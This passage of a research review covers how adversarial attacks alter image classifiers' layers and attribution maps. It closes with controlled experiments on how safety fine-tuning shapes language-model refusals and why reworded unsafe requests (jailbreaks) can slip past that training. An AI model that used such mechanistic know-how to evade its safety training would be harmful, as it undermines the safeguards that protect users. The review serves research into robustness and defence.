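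The diverging point also depends on where the network separates the two classes. In this network, most 1s form a group by the second layer, but 4s and 9s separate only at the fourth. An attack that turned a "4" into a "9" could hardly show up as a change of group before the fourth layer, even if it had altered the activations earlier.

Cantareira and colleagues report a sudden shift in all their experiments, but they do not compare successful attacks with failed ones. They could have, because an accuracy of 1.6% means the model still classified about 32 of the 2,000 altered digits correctly.

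### A panda classified as a kelpie

The second case uses MobileNet V2, a network designed for phones, with 157 layers and about 3.5 million parameters. It correctly classified a photograph of a giant panda with 93% confidence. After 200 steps of PGD altered the photograph, the network classified it as a kelpie, a breed of dog, with 99% confidence.

The network is too deep to display all at once, so Cantareira and colleagues began with 11 layers spread along its length. The lines stayed close through the first half and separated between the end of block 14 and the end of block 15. The team then displayed every layer in block 15 and traced the separation to the layer that produces the block's own output, before the network adds the output of block 14.

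The units with the highest outputs in that layer barely changed, and most of the change was in units in the middle of the range. From the 20 units that differed most, Cantareira and colleagues picked four that also had high outputs, because strong outputs are more likely to affect the classification. Units 34 and 143 had higher outputs for the original photograph, and units 89 and 152 had higher outputs for the altered one. They again did not test whether these units affected the classification.

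The background for this case was 2,000 photographs from five of the network's 1,000 classes: king penguins, eagles, golden retrievers, giant pandas and kelpies. Cantareira and colleagues chose related classes because a random sample from all the classes would have filled the chart with irrelevant objects. On small datasets, they found that 1,000 random images gave much the same profiles as the full data, but they have no such check for this case. They describe the method's dependence on a representative background as its main limitation.

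Reducing each layer's output to a single number can also distort an image's path. Suppose three classes are equally far apart in a layer's full output. On a line, one of them must lie between the other two, so an image that moves directly from the first class to the third will appear to pass through the second. UMAP also preserves neighbours better than distances. If an image lies near the border between two groups, a small change in its activations can give it new neighbours and send its line across the chart. An altered image whose activations resemble none of the background images will still be placed near the closest group. The projection may therefore make a divergence look more abrupt than it is, and checking this requires measuring distances in the layer's original dimensions.

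### AEVis and the extraction of datapaths

AEVis, an earlier tool, compares only the parts of the network that a prediction depends on. Its developers call these parts a datapath. In the version that Cao, Liu and colleagues (2020) describe in *Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, the tool searches for the smallest set of units that preserves the prediction. If $F$ is the set of all units, $p(x)$ the network's prediction and $p(x;F_s)$ its prediction when only the units in $F_s$ are active, the datapath is

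$$F_{\text{opt}} = \arg\min_{F_s \subseteq F}\; \big(p(x) - p(x;F_s)\big)^2 + \lambda\,|F_s|.$$

The first term penalises any change in the prediction, and the second penalises each unit kept. Trying every subset is impossible in a large network, so AEVis gives each unit a weight between 0 and 1 and finds good weights by gradient descent. Keeping the units with the largest activations would be simpler, but the 2018 version of *Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* includes an example where this gives a misleading result.

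The smallest set is often not unique. In a six-layer network, Cao and colleagues found two units that both detected a deer's head, and two equally good datapaths for the same deer, each using one of those units. Two images could therefore appear to take different paths only because the search made different arbitrary choices. To reduce this problem, the researchers added a penalty for choosing different units for the images being compared. The penalty also makes the paths more alike, so the layer where they diverge depends partly on the penalty's weight.

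AEVis compares the paths that three images take through a network: the original image, the altered image and an ordinary image of the wrong class. It shows where the altered image's path diverges from the original's and where it merges with that of the wrong class. An expert whose team had won a 2017 adversarial attack competition used the tool to examine an altered image of a panda that the 101-layer network ResNet-101 classified as a guenon monkey. The expert traced the divergence to a unit for black-and-white edges, which did not respond to the outline of the panda's ear in the altered image. A later unit that detects dark round shapes, such as ears and eyes, did not respond there either. Meanwhile, the altered pixels near the top right corner activated a unit for animal eyes, and later units responded as they would to a monkey's face.

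In a second case, the network classified a cannon as a racket. The expert found that units for the wheel and its shafts had stopped responding, while the cannon's mount and streaks on the ground activated units for a racket's throat and net.

These accounts trace the error back from the layer where it is obvious to an earlier one, which an activation profile does not do. They still depend on one expert's interpretation of the units, and that expert chose both images. Nobody restored the missing edge response to check whether the network would then recognise the panda.

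Cao and colleagues also counted how often a clear pattern of departure and merging occurs. Their test required the altered image's path to shift steadily from the original towards the wrong class over each of the last eight layers. On images from 100 classes, they compared each misclassified image with the most similar of 20 ordinary images of the wrong class, and 4.2% of these comparisons passed. With an earlier extraction method, 1.1% passed. The tidy progression in the two case studies is therefore unusual, at least as AEVis measures it, but because the test is strict, paths may still diverge often without passing it.

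### Activation promotion and suppression

An attack can succeed by weakening the evidence for the true class, by strengthening the evidence for a false one, or by doing both. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression*, measured the balance by dividing each altered image $x'$ into small square regions and undoing the attack in one region at a time. Let $Z_0$ and $Z_t$ be the network's scores for the true and the false class, and let $\delta_G$ be the part of the perturbation in region $G$. Then

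$$d_0 = Z_0(x'-\delta_G) - Z_0(x'), \qquad d_t = Z_t(x') - Z_t(x'-\delta_G), \qquad r = \log_2\frac{d_t}{d_0}.$$

Here $d_0$ is how much that region suppresses the true class, and $d_t$ is how much it promotes the false one. The method replaces negative values with a small positive number. If undoing the change in one region raises the true class's score by 0.5 and lowers the false class's by 2, then $r = \log_2(2/0.5) = 2$. Xu and colleagues call a region promotion-dominated if $r$ is above 1, suppression-dominated if it is below −1, and balanced in between.

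The study covered 5,000 attacked images, using four attacks and two networks. Suppression tended to occur in the regions that an attribution map marked as important for the true class, and promotion in those important for the false class. In one example, restricting an attack to the regions important for the true class raised the largest distortion in any region from 0.25 to 1.2, so suppression alone was an inefficient way to cause the misclassification.

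The same two effects appeared inside a 152-layer network. When an attack changed the network's label for an image from table lamp to studio couch, units in the last layers that normally respond to lamps became less active and those that respond to sofas became more active. When an attack changed the label from airliner to seashore, units for aeroplanes became less active and units for beaches more active, but a unit for the colour blue in an early layer responded to both images, since sky and sea are both blue.

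Unlike the profile study, this one includes an intervention. Xu and colleagues switched off ten units in the last block that were both sensitive to attacks and associated with a recognisable concept. They then attacked 1,000 test images with PGD:

| Units switched off | Accuracy without attack | After 10 steps of PGD | After 100 steps of PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 41.7% | 15.7% |
| Ten at random | 77.0% | 40.5% | 14.3% |
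| Ten sensitive units | 75.9% | 60.1% | 33.6% |

The random control makes this good evidence that the sensitive units contribute to the errors. The size of the benefit is less certain, because accuracy with the sensitive units off fell from 39.7% at 50 steps to 33.6% at 100, and a longer attack would probably have reduced it further. About two-thirds of the images were misclassified after 100 steps even with these units off, so the attack could also cause errors in other ways.

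### Divergence measured over many images

Sudden divergence is common in larger samples too, and it does not depend on a one-number projection. Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, measured the distance between the original and the altered image in each layer's full output and then calculated how much it grew from one layer to the next:

$$d_k = \frac{\lVert h_k(x_{\text{adv}}) - h_k(x)\rVert^2}{D_k}, \qquad A_k = \frac{d_{k+1}}{d_k + \varepsilon_A}.$$

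$D_k$ is the number of activations in layer $k$, and $\varepsilon_A$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If successive values of $d$ are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.30, the growth factors are about 2, 1.5 and 10, and the largest is roughly three-quarters of their sum.

They tested four network designs on each of three datasets. For comparison, they made harmless changes to the same images by cropping, flipping or adding random noise. They set a limit for each layer at three standard deviations above the average growth. At least one layer exceeded its limit for 87.5% of attacked images but only 3.6% of harmlessly altered ones. On average, the largest growth factor accounted for 70% of the total. Part of the difference between attacked and harmlessly altered images may come from the size of the initial change. An attack starts from a tiny difference, while a flipped photograph already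 differs greatly from the original at the input, which leaves less room for growth.

The location of the largest jump varied with the dataset and the network. On CIFAR-10, it was most often the final step, from the last hidden layer to the class scores, in all four designs. On CIFAR-100, it came a little earlier. On ImageNet, it was in the last group of convolutional layers for the two ResNets but in the first layers for the two VGG networks. Yun and colleagues describe the few-large-shifts pattern as dependent on the setting. Finding the diverging point in one network therefore helps little in locating it in another, even one of the same design trained on different data.

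These figures cover all the images that the attacks generated, whether or not they fooled the network, so they show that a jump is a sign of an attack but not whether it is a sign of a successful one. About 20% of images attacked with AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's set of four attacks, showed no jump and stayed within the limits at every layer. Yun and colleagues also built a detector that checks for similar inconsistencies without the original image. When it was set to flag 5% of ordinary images, an attacker who knew how it worked could fool the classifier and evade the detector on more than three-quarters of images.

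A more basic limitation of using a diverging point as a forecast is that calculating it requires the attacked image, and anyone who has that image can run the classifier to see whether the attack works. The diverging point could save effort only if profiles from a few attacks on one model predicted the results of other attacks, or of attacks on other models. Neither Cantareira and colleagues nor Yun and colleagues tested this.

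### Where an attack becomes visible and where it can be stopped

The layer where an original image and its attacked version diverge most sharply may be where a much earlier disturbance has grown large. Islam, Chacko and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers*, examined this in a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes words. They attacked 500 photographs and measured the similarity between each original and its altered version at all 12 layers (0 to 11). The pairs remained very similar in layers 0–2, drifted apart gradually in layers 3–8 and separated sharply in layers 9–11, where the altered image became more like an image of the wrong class. The sharp separation in the last layers is unsurprising, because the attack worked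 by making the final activations match those of an image from that class.

They then identified neurons that were important for the attacked images but not for the originals, and scaled down their activations. Doing this only in the last few layers left accuracy close to zero. Doing it only in layer 0 restored most of the lost accuracy, although the original and attacked images were still almost indistinguishable at that layer. Applied more widely, the method raised accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack from 11.7% to 71.3%, while accuracy on the original images fell from 88.0% to 85.7%.

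If this result is right, the units at a diverging point are mostly passing on an error that began earlier. A simpler possible explanation is that almost any disturbance near the input might spoil an adversarial perturbation, because the perturbation is finely tuned to a particular network. Unlike Xu and colleagues, Islam and colleagues report no control with randomly chosen neurons. They also report no attack designed against the modified network, and they mention that their method may hide useful gradients from the attacker, which would make the network look more robust than it is.

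### Layerwise comparisons of fine-tuned vision models

Fine-tuned models provide better evidence that early layers are important. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares CLIP, a model that classifies an image by finding the caption that fits it best, with versions that other researchers had fine-tuned on attacked images to make them robust. The first block of the robust models had little in common with any layer of the original. The original's first block most resembled the third to sixth blocks of the robust models, as if fine-tuning had added a new stage at the start and moved the usual processing later.

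Nie and colleagues then replaced parts of the original CLIP with the corresponding parts of a robust version called FARE, starting from the input, and tested each hybrid with AutoAttack at a budget of 4/255. With no parts replaced, robustness was 0%. Replacing only the layer that first converts image patches into activations raised it to 55.0%, and also replacing the first block's attention module raised it to 80.7%. Replacing the remaining layers added little. On a dataset of flowers not used in the fine-tuning, replacing more of the later layers reduced accuracy both with and without an attack.

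The two early parts seem to work in different ways. The first acts as a blur, weakening the fine-grained patterns that attacks tend to use. The second now produces nearly the same output whatever the image. Its output for a plain white picture had an average similarity of 0.95 to its output for 500 random photographs, compared with 0.37 in the original CLIP. Nie and colleagues tested this explanation by adding a blur and a fixed signal in the first block to the original model, without changing its weights. After they tuned the signal on 2,000 images, this model outperformed FARE by 4.4% under attack and by 10.8% on unaltered images, averaged over 16 datasets. Building a robust model from the explanation supports it much more strongly than observing a difference between two paths.

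Nie and colleagues used fine-tuning to try to increase robustness, so their study does not show how ordinary fine-tuning reduces it. Their results do suggest that, if robustness depends mainly on the first layers, fine-tuning that leaves those layers frozen should preserve more of it than fine-tuning that changes them. The study did not compare ordinary fine-tuning methods, so this hypothesis remains untested there.

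The choice of measure can also determine whether fine-tuning appears to have changed a model internally. Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, fine-tuned a vision transformer on blurred or noisy photographs. They call this adversarial fine-tuning, although the blur and noise were not designed to fool the model. Training on blur raised accuracy on new blurred images from 64.9% to as much as 75.3%, but training on one type of distortion did not help with the other.

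When Gao and colleagues applied the model's final classifier to its intermediate layers, the correct class emerged at an earlier layer after fine-tuning than it had before. They also compared clean and blurred versions of the same image near the end of the network using sparse autoencoders, which represent a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. By this measure, the two versions were about as similar after fine-tuning as before. Of the two measures, only the first would have predicted the improvement in accuracy.

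## Attribution maps compared between robust and ordinary image classifiers

Adversarially trained image classifiers tend to have clearer attribution maps than ordinary ones. An ordinary network's gradient map often looks like noise, while a robust network's map highlights the object. Experiments support this link for gradient-based maps, and training a network to have better gradients can make it more robust. But other changes can make maps clearer without improving robustness, and the model with the clearest maps is often not the most robust. A developer therefore can't reliably judge a fine-tuned model's robustness by looking at its maps instead of attacking it.

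### Gradients and the nearest decision boundary

Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021), in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, explain the link between robustness and interpretability geometrically, using the plain gradient map $g(x) = \nabla_x f(x)$ of the model's score $f$.

A decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the model switches from one class to another. Its normal is the direction perpendicular to it, which is the shortest way across.

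For a linear classifier, the gradient is perpendicular to the decision boundary. Suppose a model with two features chooses class A whenever $f(x) = 3x_1 + 4x_2 - 10$ is positive. Its gradient is $(3, 4)$ everywhere. The point $(2, 3)$ scores 8, so it lies $8/\sqrt{3^2+4^2} = 1.6$ from the boundary, and the shortest path runs against the gradient to $(1.04, 1.72)$, where the score is zero. A gradient map therefore shows the most damaging direction but not the distance to the boundary. If the constant were −17 instead of −10, the same point would score 1 and lie only 0.2 from the boundary, but its map would be the same.

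Networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input, are linear only within small regions. The nearest boundary may lie in another region, where the gradient is different. Consider

$$f(x) = 4 + x_1 - 10\max(0,\, x_2 - 1)$$

at the point $(0, 0.9)$. The gradient there is $(1, 0)$, so the map gives the second feature no importance. Yet the nearest boundary is about 0.5 away, almost entirely in the direction of the second feature. Wang and colleagues take the success of attacks that recompute the gradient at every step, compared with attacks that use it once, as evidence that real networks often have this problem.

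They prove that the problem is limited if the map is stable. Suppose that moving the input a short distance changes the gradient by at most $\lambda$ times that distance, and that the nearest boundary point $x'$ is within the range where this holds. Then

$$\lVert n - g(x)\rVert \leq \lambda\,\lVert x - x'\rVert,$$

where $n$ is the normal at $x'$, scaled to the length of the gradient there. The condition concerns the stability of the map, which is not the same as the robustness of the prediction. A more robust model also has a more distant boundary, which loosens the bound unless $\lambda$ falls by more than the distance grows.

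On 1,500 photographs, the average distance between the gradient at the image and the gradient at the nearest adversarial example found was 8.48 for an ordinary ResNet-50. For three adversarially trained versions, it was between 0.41 and 2.25. This fits the theory, but the distance depends on the gradients' lengths as well as their directions. Two gradients at right angles are 8.5 apart if each has length 6, but 0.42 apart if each has length 0.3. Adversarial training also shrinks gradients, so part of the difference may be unrelated to alignment.

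Wang and colleagues then used the boundary to improve the maps of ordinary models. Their method is a version of integrated gradients that starts from the nearest adversarial example instead of a black image. It made the ordinary ResNet-50's maps much clearer without changing the network, raising the share of positive scores inside the box around the object from 0.51 to 0.87. Standard integrated gradients reached 0.65 on a robust ResNet-50. The robust model still scored higher on another measure, the share of total attribution inside the box (0.65 against 0.54).

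### Why adversarial training makes gradients sparse

Robust models' maps are often sparse, meaning that a few pixels have most of the total attribution. A linear model with weights $(w_1, w_2)$ again shows why. An attacker who can change every feature by up to $\epsilon$ can move the model's output by up to $\epsilon(|w_1| + |w_2|)$. This is $7\epsilon$ with weights $(3, 4)$ but $5\epsilon$ with weights $(5, 0)$, although both gradients have length 5. Training against this attack therefore favours the sparser gradient.

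Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, extend this argument to networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. They study a training objective closely related to adversarial training, and let the amount of data and the number of units grow while the attack budget shrinks to zero. In that limit, training selects from the most accurate classifiers one that minimises

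$$\int \lVert\nabla f(x)\rVert_1\, d\mu(x) + \alpha\,[f]_{\mathcal B}.$$

The first term is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, averaged over the data, and the second measures the network's complexity. Penalizing absolute values tends to push small entries to zero.

The theorem shows that adversarial training leads to sparse gradients, but having sparse gradients does not necessarily make a model robust. For example, two models with gradients of $(5, 0)$ and $(50, 0)$ have equally sparse gradients, but at a score of 8 the first model's decision boundary is 1.6 away and the second's is 0.16 away.

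Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found that randomised smoothing, like adversarial training, can give a classifier clear gradients. Randomised smoothing makes a classifier robust by combining its predictions on many noisy copies of an image. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, offer an explanation that covers both methods. Realistic images occupy a small part of the space of all possible pixel values, and this part is called the data manifold. They prove that, for very small random noise, a gradient lies along the manifold exactly to the extent that the model is less sensitive to changes that leave the manifold than to changes in general.

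Clarity therefore depends on how sensitive the model is to some directions relative to others. If a model became ten times as sensitive in every direction while the margin between its classes stayed the same, its gradients would be equally well aligned, but a much smaller perturbation would change its prediction. A classifier that gives every image the same label is perfectly robust, but its gradient is zero. Srinivas and colleagues distinguish weak, well-matched and excessive robustness, which have different effects on alignment and accuracy.

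### Twelve networks and nine attribution methods

The link also depends on how the map is made. *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?* (Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues, 2022) compared ordinary and adversarially trained versions of five convolutional designs: AlexNet, GoogLeNet, ResNet-50, DenseNet-161 and MobileNet-v2. It also included two ResNet-50s trained with AdvProp, which uses both original and attacked images. Under a seven-step PGD attack, accuracy was at most 0.51% for the ordinary networks and between 22% and 42% for the adversarially trained ones.

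For each network, up to nine methods produced maps of 2,000 correctly classified photographs. The Pointing Game score is the percentage of images in which the highest-scoring pixel lies inside a hand-drawn box around the object. The stricter localisation score requires a box derived from the map to overlap sufficiently with the hand-drawn one. On both measures, robust networks did significantly better than ordinary ones with the three gradient-based methods. The two kinds of network did not differ significantly with methods that weight the last layer's feature maps, such as GradCAM, or with methods that hide parts of the image and measure how the network's score changes.

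Two other common measures gave contradictory results, with robust networks scoring better on Deletion and ordinary networks scoring better on Insertion. Deletion removes the highest-scoring pixels first and tracks how quickly the model's confidence falls, while Insertion adds those pixels to a blank image. Nourelahi and colleagues traced the contradiction to differences in the networks' confidence. Average confidence was 0.89 for the ordinary ResNet-50 and 0.56 for the robust one, and across networks it had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the Deletion score. Anyone using these measures to compare an upstream and a downstream model could therefore mistake a change in confidence for a change in explanation quality.

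The four versions of ResNet-50 show how poorly map quality can rank models. The map scores below are averages over eight attribution methods.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Accuracy under attack | Pointing Game | Localisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.4% | 80.1 | 46.1 |
| Adversarial | 36.1% | 84.6 | 53.3 |
| AdvProp, one-step attacks | 69.0% | 83.3 | 50.1 |
| AdvProp, five-step attacks | 73.6% | 78.5 | 48.1 |

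The network with the highest accuracy under attack has the lowest Pointing Game score. The published figures give a rank correlation between accuracy under attack and localisation of 0.27 across all 12 networks and 0.53 across the ten that don't use AdvProp, and neither is statistically significant at the 5% level. A stronger attack might considerably reduce the AdvProp networks' accuracy, since seven steps of PGD is a weak test. The ordinary GoogLeNet, with 0.08% accuracy under attack, has a better localisation score than the robust MobileNet or AlexNet. Gradient maps alone might rank the networks better, because the localisation scores are averages that include methods for which robustness made no difference.

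### Training for aligned or stable maps

To find out whether better gradients cause robustness, researchers have to change the gradients and then attack the model. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, did this without showing the network any attacked images. They added a term to the training loss that rewards the gradient for pointing the same way as a target gradient $g$:

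$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda\sum_{k}\Big(1 - \cos\big(\nabla_x f_k(x),\, g(x,k)\big)\Big).$$

Here $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual classification loss and $k$ runs over the classes. The best targets came from a diffusion model, a type of image generator, which can estimate how to make an image look more like class $k$. A cruder target pointed towards the average training image of the class.

On CIFAR-10, an ordinary ResNet-18 had 0% accuracy under AutoAttack. With the diffusion targets, accuracy under attack was 55.4% when the limit applied to the total size of the perturbation and 24.0% when it applied to each pixel (8/255). Networks adversarially trained for the same type of limit reached 60.8% and 37.6%. Even the average-image target gave 47.3% and 11.2%. Raising $\lambda$ made the gradients look more meaningful and the networks more robust. This is good evidence that aligning gradients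 can cause robustness, although Ganz and colleagues judged the degree of alignment by eye. The gain in robustness came with a drop in accuracy on unattacked images, from 93.6% to 78.6%.

Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification*, trained for stability instead. Their argument applies to maps $I(x,c)$ whose entries add up to the model's score for class $c$. Suppose an attack changes the prediction from $y$ to $y'$. The score for $y$ must fall relative to the score for $y'$ by at least the original margin between them, so the two maps together must change by at least as much:

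$$\tfrac12\Big(\lVert I(x,y)-I(x',y)\rVert_1 + \lVert I(x,y')-I(x',y')\rVert_1\Big) \;\geq\; \tfrac12\big(f_y(x)-f_{y'}(x)\big).$$

If the original scores are 8 and 2, for instance, any successful attack must change the maps by at least 3 on this measure.

Boopathy and colleagues trained networks to limit how much a small perturbation could change their attribution maps. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, two versions of the method kept 27.0% and 29.0% accuracy under a 200-step PGD attack, compared with 17.0% for adversarial training. Stabilising only the true class's map gave 6.5%, about the same as ordinary training. The test used only 200 images, and its adversarial training result is weak, so the comparison overstates the new method's advantage. Ganz and colleagues obtained 37.6% from adversarial training at the same limit, with a stronger attack and a smaller network. The new method also searches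 for harmful perturbations during training and limits a quantity that restrains the class scores, so it is closer to another form of robust training than to a test of whether clear maps alone protect a network.

The experiment most relevant to fine-tuning is in *Improving Interpretability via Regularization of Neural Activation Sensitivity*, by Moshe, Fidel and colleagues (2022). They took two networks trained on ImageNet and trained them further on ImageNette, a ten-class subset. Their own method, NsLoss, penalises neurons whose activations change when random noise is added to the image. Jacobian regularisation penalises large gradients. Faithfulness in the table estimates how well a map's scores match the effect of removing the pixels.

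| Further training | PreResNet10: accuracy under AutoAttack | Sparseness | Faithfulness | VGG19: accuracy under AutoAttack | Sparseness | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0% | 0.59 | −0.22 | 2% | 0.64 | −0.18 |
| NsLoss | 49% | 0.68 | 0.46 | 13% | 0.74 | −0.08 |
| Jacobian | 47% | 0.65 | 0.15 | 15% | 0.67 | −0.13 |
| Adversarial | 58% | 0.64 | 0.42 | 42% | 0.69 | −0.22 |

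Sparseness separates standard fine-tuning from the other three methods in both networks, but it does not rank those three correctly by robustness. The most robust VGG19 has the least faithful maps of the four. Choosing the VGG19 with the sparsest and most faithful maps would give 13% accuracy under attack, when another reaches 42%.

People can also prefer the attribution maps of a model that is no more robust. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, added a block that blurs an early layer's feature maps during adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack barely changed (54.3% without the block and 53.9% with it), and on a dataset of clothing images it fell slightly, from 67.7% to 66.8%. They showed gradient maps for both datasets to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision. When asked which map was most comprehensible, 58% chose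 the one from the model with the blurring block, 27% the plain adversarially trained model's and 15% the ordinary model's.

Bhusal and colleagues found that adversarial training made attribution maps sparser and steadier under random noise, but less stable relative to changes in the model's output. A map could change noticeably while the class scores hardly changed.

### Composite images built from explanations

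Concept-based explanations try to identify what a network detects as well as where. Herdt and Otero Baguer (2025), in *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting*, collected up to 60 images that a network assigned to a class, kept the hidden activations that supported the class and reduced them to six recurring features. For each feature, they found the closest-matching crop from a photograph the network had assigned to another class, then stacked the six crops into one image. The network classified one such image as a basketball, although its crops came from photographs classified as a balloon, a racket, a wooden spoon, a rugby ball and two volleyballs.

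An ordinary ResNet-50 assigned a composite of six image crops to the intended class for 71.0% of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and an adversarially trained one did so for 42.9%. With features from an earlier layer, the figures were 30.0% and 14.0%. The lower figures may mean only that the six features explain the robust network less well, since the researchers designed the test to check their explanations. They don't establish that the robust network is harder to fool, because a composite of six crops has no correct label. The robust network also had the lower figure, 72.8% against 94.1%, when the crops could come from images of the intended class, where assigning the composite to that class is hardly a mistake.

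Another experiment by Herdt and Otero Baguer suggests the opposite. They shifted hidden activations along a direction that separates two classes, which raised the average score for the new class from almost zero to 0.64 in the robust network but only to 0.34 in the ordinary one. The study included only one adversarially trained network, so both results provide little evidence about robust models in general.

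### Manipulating the maps

One objection to using maps as evidence of robustness is that the maps can themselves be attacked. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which imperceptible changes to an image distorted its map without changing the prediction. *eXIAA* (2025) presents an attack on maps produced for a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer by plain gradients, integrated gradients and a third method. *Explainability-Guided Defense* (2026) cites similar weaknesses in LIME and SHAP, two popular methods that estimate each feature's contribution by varying the input instead of using gradients.

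Robust training can make attribution maps harder to manipulate. Boopathy and colleagues perturbed images from a subset of ImageNet by up to 8/255 to alter their maps, then measured the rank correlation between the original and altered maps. It was 0.67 for an ordinary network, 0.88 after adversarial training and about 0.95 after training designed to keep maps stable. However, *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* points out that a very stable map can still highlight a misleading region.

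Boopathy and colleagues also address the worry that an attacker could change the prediction while keeping the map looking normal. Earlier attacks had done this when the defender compared maps for only one class. The inequality above rules it out for the true and false classes together if the original margin is large. However, a defender would need the original image to detect attacks with this inequality, and that image is normally unavailable during an attack.

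Neither reply deals with a supplier who wants a weak model to look robust. The supplier controls the training and can optimise for attractive maps, whereas an attacker who can alter only individual inputs cannot affect maps that a developer makes from private, clean images. Bhusal and colleagues' blurring block shows that a small change to the network can make maps more appealing without making the model more robust.

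### From clear maps to a forecast

Most of this evidence doesn't show how reliably clear attribution maps predict robustness. Wang and colleagues and Nourelahi and colleagues compared models of known robustness and examined their maps, which indicates how often robust models have clear maps. A developer with an untested model needs to know how often models with clear maps are robust, which can be a much lower figure. If 5 of 100 models are robust and all 5 have clear maps, but 10 of the other 95 do too, only a third of the models with clear maps are robust.

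Ganz et al. and Boopathy et al. changed the gradients or maps and measured robustness, but they studied models trained with a particular objective, so their results do not establish that a model whose maps are clear for some other reason will be robust. None of these four studies set a threshold for clarity on one group of models and tested it on another.

Without robust training, fine-tuned models may also show little variation in attack success for attribution maps to predict. Moshe and colleagues' two standard fine-tuned networks had 0% and 2% accuracy under AutoAttack, so differences between their maps could hardly help predict attack success at that strength. Separating such models would require smaller perturbations. In more recent work on vision transformers, Gao and colleagues found that their fine-tuning on blurred or noisy photographs also changed where the model's attention fell,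 but they did not test whether those changes predicted attack success.

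## Controlled experiments on what safety fine-tuning changes inside a model

Two released chat models usually differ in size, training data and training method, so comparing their activations cannot show which difference made one easier to jailbreak. In controlled experiments, researchers train several models from the same starting point and change only one thing. The most detailed experiment used a tiny model and an invented language. Safety fine-tuning made a small change to the model's weights, which acted on unsafe inputs but mostly not on successful attacks. Experiments on real language models have since confirmed that the training method affects how a model computes a refusal. In these experiments, some pairs of models had similar internals but very different attack success rates.

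### An artificial language with unsafe requests

Whether a request is dangerous depends on both the task and its object. "Design a bomb" is dangerous, but "design a bicycle" and "give the history of bombs" are harmless. Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, built a language with this property. Each input contains two task symbols and a string of 15 to 25 text symbols produced by a random grammar. Each task symbol stands for a rule that replaces every text symbol with another, and the correct output is the result of applying both rules in turn. If one rule moved each letter forward by one place in the alphabet and the other by two, the correct output for "a c" would be "d f".

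The text comes from one of two parts of the grammar, one representing a harmless subject, such as bicycles, and the other a dangerous one, such as bombs. Of the ten tasks used in safety training, two are safe with either kind of text and two are unsafe with either. The other six are safe with harmless text and unsafe with dangerous text, so the model has to consider the task and the text together. For an unsafe input, it should output only a "null" symbol, which imitates the uniform wording of real refusals.

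The network had six transformer blocks and about three million weights, nearly 60,000 times fewer than GPT-3. Jain and colleagues first trained it to follow every instruction, then applied three methods of safety training. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model only on the preferred response, which is the correct output for a safe input and the null symbol for an unsafe one. Unlearning also penalises the model for giving the response it should avoid. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model to favour the preferred response over the rejected one by more than it did before safety training. The researchers ran each method at two learning rates, which set how far the weights move at each step.

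### A small weight change that separates unsafe inputs

To measure how well a layer distinguishes the two kinds of input, Jain and colleagues averaged its activations over safe inputs to get $\mu_S$ and over unsafe inputs to get $\mu_U$. For an input with activations $a$, they then calculated

$$\tau = \lVert a - \mu_U\rVert - \lVert a - \mu_S\rVert.$$

An input at a distance of 5 from the unsafe average and 2 from the safe one has $\tau = 3$. After safety training, $\tau$ was positive for safe inputs and negative for unsafe ones, most clearly in the deeper layers. DPO and unlearning produced a wider gap than supervised fine-tuning, and DPO produced a wider gap at the higher learning rate. Safety training also changed the shape of the unsafe group. After DPO, a single direction accounted for 62% of the variation among unsafe inputs in the last block, compared with 12% among safe inputs.

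The researchers traced the separation to the MLPs, the parts of each block that process each position in the text separately. Safety training changes an MLP weight matrix from $W$ to $W + \Delta W$, so its output for an input $a$ becomes $Wa + \Delta W a$. They found that $\Delta W a$ was close to zero for safe inputs but not for unsafe ones, and that it pointed mostly in directions that $W$ could not produce for any input.

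A toy layer shows how this creates two groups. Let $W$ turn $(a_1, a_2)$ into $(a_1, a_2, 0)$, and let $\Delta W$ add $(0, 0, 5a_2)$. Suppose $a_2$ is 0 for a safe input and 1 for an unsafe one. The outputs for $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$ are 1 apart before safety training. After training, they are $(1, 0, 0)$ and $(1, 1, 5)$, which are 5.1 apart. But if rewording the unsafe request lowers $a_2$ to 0.1, its output is $(1, 0.1, 0.5)$, which is close to the safe output.

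The finding about directions needs a baseline. The first matrix in each MLP turns 192 numbers into 768, so its outputs span at most a quarter of the available dimensions, and about three-quarters of a random change would lie outside them. The informative comparison is with a model given more instruction training but no refusal training. Much less of its weight change lay outside the original directions than after safety training.

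An intervention by Jain and colleagues supports the claim that $\Delta W$ produces the refusals. They set the weights to $W + \alpha\Delta W$ and varied $\alpha$ from 0 (no safety training) to 1.5 (1.5 times the weight change from training). The two groups moved further apart as $\alpha$ rose. In the model trained with supervised fine-tuning, raising $\alpha$ above 1 also made jailbreaks less successful, with little loss of accuracy on safe inputs. The DPO and unlearning models did not benefit this way. Adding the weight change from unlearning to the supervised model also helped.

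### Attacks that resemble safe inputs

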